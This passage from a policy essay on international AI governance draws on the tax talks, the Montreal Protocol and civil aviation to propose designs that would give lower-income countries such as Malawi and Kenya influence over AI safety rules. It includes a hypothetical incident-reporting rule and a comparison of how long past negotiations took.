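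The tax talks also cast doubt on the idea that including more countries makes negotiations much slower. The small group took about two years to complete the BEPS package. The Inclusive Framework, with some 140 members, took about two years and eight months to get from its 2019 consultation to the two-pillar deal. The United States has contributed much more to the later delay over Pillar One than Kenya or Sri Lanka has. But the inclusive talks may have moved that fast partly because most members said little and the others overruled the four that refused the deal.

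A small group of countries that included neither the United States nor China would give up wide participation without gaining much power over AI developers.

Speed matters most for the gravest dangers, where governments' interests also differ least. That makes a reasonable case for letting a few states begin with tests for pathogens and cyberattacks, but not for letting them settle access and liability in the same package. All countries can take part in some of the technical work from the start. At the UN Dialogue in Geneva, Costa Rica proposed a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House suggests that this could include shared terms, compatible incident reports and methods for testing models in several languages, none of which requires US or Chinese permission.

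## Designs that could give lower-income countries influence

Countries with little bargaining power depend heavily on procedure. Rules about who writes the first draft, or how many votes a text needs, can give a country like Malawi influence that its small market would not. But such rules can't restrain the United States and China until those countries accept them, and some designs require much larger concessions from them than others.

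### Entry before the agenda is fixed

Countries that joined the tax talks after 2015 had to accept 15 actions that others had chosen. An AI body could instead ask every member to name the problems before anyone circulates a draft. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a 24-month schedule for the UN. Governments would spend six months on priorities and gaps, a year exploring them with evidence from the Scientific Panel, and six months producing a text. Small missions could contribute online or in writing, and regional consultations would come before the final version.

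Even this plan settles much of the agenda early. It names six annexes, on subjects from frontier evaluations to AI in public services, for governments to endorse within the first six months. A country that wanted an annex on compensation for victims would have little time to propose one.

Joining negotiations early doesn't guarantee that a country will accept the resulting rules. None of the five Latin American states that helped draft the Council of Europe's AI treaty had signed it by July 2025, according to Okolo and Raji.

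A secretariat can also drop a proposal when it merges the options, as happened to most of the G24's proposal in 2019. To prevent this, an AI body could require its secretariat to publish every draft, with a written reason for accepting or rejecting each proposal. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) recommends hearings on how an AI body reaches its major decisions. A small state could use the published reasons at such a hearing, though this would achieve little unless the hearing could send a text back for revision.

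### Regional technical bodies

Inviting a ministry early helps little if it has nobody to send. ATAF's record shows that officials from countries with few specialists can change an OECD text if they prepare together. Okolo and Raji want regional AI hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta to build expertise and contribute their work to global talks. They also want governments to pay for travel and local research.

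Hiring specialists would cost little compared with what African governments hope to spend on AI. Okolo and Raji report that 49 African states endorsed a declaration in 2025 that came with a proposed $60 billion fund for new companies and infrastructure. If the money were raised, one ten-thousandth of it, or $6 million, could pay 20 specialists $100,000 a year for three years.

Regular contributions from members would make the body less dependent on donors than ATAF has been. But its joint positions might reflect what Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa want more than what Malawi wants, which would make Malawi a rule-taker within its own bloc. Rotating the chair and letting members record dissents would help a little.

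### Reserved seats and drafting roles

The treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, divides council seats among three kinds of state: those most important in air transport, those that contribute most to navigation facilities, and those needed to represent every major region. The Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, reserves one board seat for the least developed countries and another for small island states. An AI body would do well to define its reserved seats as specifically, because a seat reserved for "developing countries" could go to India or South Africa every time.

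The tax talks, in which the OECD's secretariat usually wrote the draft, suggest that drafting matters more than having a seat in the negotiations. Each chapter of an AI testing standard could have two lead drafters, one from a country with a frontier developer and one from a country without. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, commonly has one person from a developed country and one from a developing country lead each working group. Both lead drafters of a chapter would need staff, because if one has 20 engineers and the other has none, the first will write it.

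### Two majorities and a fund, as in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators. Rich countries used most of them, but China and India expected to build refrigerators for a large share of humanity. If they had used CFCs, they would have undone much of the benefit of other countries' cuts. Neither signed in 1987. In 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. If a factory using CFCs cost $2 million and a safer one cost $2.5 million, for example, the fund could cover the $500,000 difference. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

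The parties also changed how they vote on tightening the limits when they can't reach consensus. Originally, a decision needed a two-thirds majority from countries that together used at least half of the chemicals, which protected the largest users. The 1990 amendment replaced the usage requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of all the others. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it.

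If 145 developing countries and 45 others vote, a proposal needs 127 votes, including at least 73 from developing countries and 23 from the others. The developing countries can't pass it alone, and the others need the support of at least 82 developing countries to reach 127. The fund's executive committee follows the same principle, with seven members from each group.

The evidence is better for the fund than for the voting rule. China and India joined soon after the parties agreed on the fund, and every UN member eventually ratified the treaty, although cheaper substitutes and limits on trade with non-members also encouraged countries to join. The parties have nearly always reached consensus, so any effect of the voting rule must come mostly from negotiators knowing what would happen if consensus failed.

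An AI fund could pay for regulators, secure computers and staff to read incident reports. Charging a developer 0.01% of its $50 billion annual revenue would raise $5 million a year. A double-majority voting rule could require separate majorities of the host states and the other members. The United States and China would each have a veto, but they couldn't rewrite the rules without a majority of the other members.

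The comparison with the ozone treaty is weakest on bargaining power. China and India could have undone much of that treaty by staying out, but Malawi's absence would barely weaken an AI safety treaty. The hosts therefore have little reason to pay for Malawi's consent. Malawi's best chance might be for a larger country to demand a fund that all developing countries could use.

### Audits paired with assistance, as in civil aviation

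A country that fails an international audit may only need more inspectors. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has required audits of national safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors examine a country's aviation laws, its regulator's staff and its system for licensing and inspection. The country then writes a plan to correct the weaknesses, and ICAO and other donors offer training and technical help. Neighbours can also share the work, as Kenya and its partners in the East African Community did when they set up a joint agency for aviation safety and security in 2007.

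An AI body could promise that no country would face a trade penalty until it had received a funded plan and reasonable time to carry it out. Aviation shows why this support should come before penalties. The EU keeps its own list of airlines banned from its airspace, and Zambia's carriers were on it from 2009 to 2016.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare et al., 2024) goes further than training by proposing an international agency that would accredit national AI safety bodies. The agency would also license and audit AI directly in countries without such a body. Malawi could get a competent inspector at once, but it might never hire its own. Setting a date to hand the work to a national body, and training its staff beforehand, would reduce that risk.

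ICAO may also be hard to copy today. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection on lessons from older institutions, notes that governments were more willing to make formal treaties when they founded ICAO near the end of the Second World War. Many formal and informal bodies now compete over the same subject. An AI agency might therefore have to begin with voluntary audits, and the countries most in need of help might be the least willing to publish the results.

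### Duties that vary with capacity

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low use of ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to meet its limits. The World Internet Conference recommends a similar principle for AI, under which a country's duties would depend on its development, technical capacity and existing institutions. Leading developers would assess the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would keep a right to supervise them.

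In a safety framework, this flexibility should apply to governments and not to models. Kenya could have two years to open an AI incident office, while Malawi could have five, or share an office with its neighbours. But a frontier model trained in Kenya would need the same pathogen test as one trained in California. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the test by renting a data centre in a country where the safety duties had not yet begun.

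The body would need to choose carefully which countries get extra time. China counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, but giving it extra years to supervise some of the world's most advanced AI companies would make no sense. The body could limit extra time to countries with small regulators and no frontier developer. Extra time alone also doesn't give a country influence, since the country may have had no part in writing the rule.

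### Shared evaluation facilities and access to results

More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, according to UN figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite. The World Internet Conference wants countries to build shared testing platforms and collections of standard tests. A regional group could then choose what to test without buying its own machines. At the earlier example's price of $10,000 a round, it could commission 20 rounds of tests on AI agents a year for $200,000.

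Access to models is harder to share. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews research suggesting that government institutes may get the deepest access only to models developed in their own countries, in which case they would have to recognise each other's results. The same research recommends regional institutes for states that lack the means to test models.

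With recognition alone, Malawi would have to trust a result it couldn't examine. A treaty could give every government a plain summary, let cleared staff at regional institutes read the technical report, and restrict details about weapons to a few specialists. It could also reserve part of the shared facility's time for regions without an institute, because countries that already have engineers would otherwise fill the schedule. Access to unreleased models would still depend on the developer or its home government.

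### Exemptions on equal terms

The OECD's tax exemption was formally open to all countries, but its terms fit only the United States, so an AI body would need a stricter rule of equal treatment. It could set the criteria for exemptions before any country applied and base them on results. For example, a country could use its own pathogen test if independent testers found that it identified at least as many dangerous models as the international test. The exemption would expire after two years unless the testers confirmed that this was still true.

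In civil aviation, a state may depart from an ICAO standard, but it has to notify the organisation, which informs the other members. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a hospital in Malawi could at least find out before buying a model that a required test had not been done.

Countries without frontier developers would rarely use exemptions, so they would gain more from limiting the exemptions available to others. For instance, no exemption should remove a developer's duty to warn foreign governments about an attack. A powerful state could still ignore the limits or leave the agreement. The World Internet Conference hopes to discourage arbitrary withdrawals by tying a country's reputation to its record of participation, but reputation did little to restrain the United States on tax.

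### What the AI proposals would give lower-income countries

Several researchers want an AI treaty to take the same form as the UN tax treaty, a framework convention with separate protocols. Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024) that an AI convention should have a wide scope but also contain specific duties wherever states already agree. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, including ones on public safety, access to AI and sharing its economic gains. They would begin with safety, because a catastrophe could come soon and every country wants to avoid one. A core group of countries could adopt that protocol before it applied to everyone.

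This order is risky for lower-income countries because the hosts would have less reason to negotiate over access once they had the safety rules they wanted. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also argue that governments are more likely to accept and keep promises to share AI's gains if they make them before the gains arrive, which is another good reason to negotiate benefit-sharing early. Scholefield and colleagues report that Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols at the outset, with a timetable for each. Governments could go further and delay some less urgent safety duties until they had adopted the protocol on access.

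Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If the testing institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause the model's development. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold. If today's network of institutes did this work, Kenya would be the only developing country directly involved.

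| Proposal | What it offers beyond attendance | Main weakness for lower-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues: convention with protocols | Licensing and audits where no national body exists; possible protocols on access and benefits | No rule on seats or votes for the council that would set risk thresholds |
| Scholefield and colleagues: conditional treaty | Ways for citizens to report harm; benefit-sharing and trade as reasons to join | Leaves global inequality outside its scope |
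| Camelli and de Mooij: UN roadmap | Regional consultations on drafts; shared computing and multilingual data | Annexes create no binding duties; funding is voluntary |
| Okolo and Raji: inclusion reforms | Regional working groups with decision-making power; a part in standards from the start | Leading states would have to give up control |
| World Internet Conference: UN-centred framework | Hearings, duties that vary with capacity, and development funds | Depends on the hosts accepting a stronger UN role |

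The last two proposals pay the most attention to who decides. Okolo and Raji reject the practice of inviting countries to sign agreements that others have already drafted. A Cambridge researcher helped lead the World Internet Conference report, and its contributors came from several regions, but its writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. A lower-income country might like many of the report's ideas and still ask to do the drafting.

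The UN roadmap has more immediate problems. The Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget, and its first meeting produced a summary of the discussion instead of the agreed outline Camelli and de Mooij had hoped for. The Dialogue also cannot make rules, so governments would need to give it a new mandate or move the text elsewhere before the roadmap could become binding.

### A hypothetical rule on incident reports

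Suppose eight rich governments draft a rule without consulting anyone else. The rule requires frontier developers to report to their home regulator, within 15 days, any single incident that kills someone or causes more than $1 million of damage. The regulator must keep the report confidential.

Criminals then use an AI agent to impersonate a mobile-money company in Swahili. Over 30 days they take $30 each from 20,000 Kenyans, or $600,000 in all. The developer closes their accounts but files no report, because each theft is a separate event. Three weeks later the criminals start again in Chichewa and take $10 each from 15,000 Malawians.

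Under the alternative designs, an African technical body brings records of earlier mobile-money frauds to the first meeting, and a Kenyan official is one of two lead drafters.

| Question | Closed group's draft | Draft under the alternative designs |
|---|---|---|
| What must a developer report? | A death, or $1 million of damage in one event | The same, plus linked incidents that affect 10,000 people in total |
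| Who else can report? | Nobody | Governments and citizens, in the main languages of each region |
| Who receives a warning? | The developer's home regulator | Every government, within 72 hours; sensitive details stay restricted |
| What must member states do? | Open a five-person office within a year | Kenya has two years; Malawi can use a regional office that the fund supports |
| Can a state exempt its developers? | Yes, if it considers its own law equivalent | Only after an independent review, and never from the duty to warn |

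If the thefts are spread evenly and the developer links them promptly, the count reaches 10,000 victims on day 15. By the time the warning goes out on day 18, about 12,000 Kenyans have lost a total of $360,000, but mobile-money companies can still protect some of the other 8,000. Malawi receives the warning about a month before the criminals arrive.

The regional office also makes the rule affordable. If 15 countries each employed five people at $40,000 a year, they would spend $3 million a year in total. A regional office with 20 people at the same salary would cost $800,000, or about $53,000 per country, and the fund could pay Malawi's share.

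Kenya would gain a rule that recognises a form of fraud common there, and published drafts would show whether its official had added the 10,000-victim test. Malawi would gain mainly from the warning and the shared office. Its influence would be harder to prove unless it had shaped the African group's position.

The developer's home government would still have to enforce the rule, and might agree to do so fairly easily because a short warning takes little effort and reveals no commercial secrets. A demand for compensation, or for the full records of what the agent did, would meet much more resistance. The drafters would have to test the lower threshold on past cases first, because it could produce so many reports that a small office would miss the serious ones.

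### Would inclusion take too long?

The main objection to these designs is that they would slow down urgent rules. Earlier negotiations give a mixed answer.

| Agreement | Countries involved | Time to agree on the text | What took longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEPS package | About 46 | About 2 years | Bringing in other countries |
| Two-pillar tax deal | About 140 | 2 years and 8 months after the 2019 consultation | Pillar One has still not taken effect |
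| Montreal Protocol | 24 and the European Community signed at first | 9 months of formal talks, after 3 years on a framework treaty | Agreement on the fund came in 1990 and universal ratification in 2009 |
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation | 52 signed at first | 37 days in 1944 | Entry into force took 28 months; compulsory audits began in 1999 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 46 members, the EU and 11 other states | About 2 years | Bringing in signatories from other regions |

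The estimate for the AI convention comes from GPPi, a research institute in Berlin. The quickest agreements were not very inclusive. Most of Africa was under colonial rule when governments met in Chicago, and China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty until its members offered better terms. But the longest delays came after governments had agreed on a text. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN to lead but accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards.

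Two years would be too long to wait for a first pathogen test, given how quickly AI is improving. Some details need even faster revision. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to update computing thresholds as often as every couple of months, which a conference of 140 governments could not do. A small expert committee with seats for each region could make those changes within bounds that all members had approved. The ozone treaty lets its parties tighten existing limits without every parliament ratifying the change.

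A small group could also issue first rules that expire after 18 months unless a wider body renews them. The group would then have to argue for keeping a rule, rather than newcomers having to argue for changing it. For pathogen tests, the old rule should stay in force until members agree on a replacement, so that no government could end the tests by stalling. The parts on languages, costs and access to results could expire on schedule.
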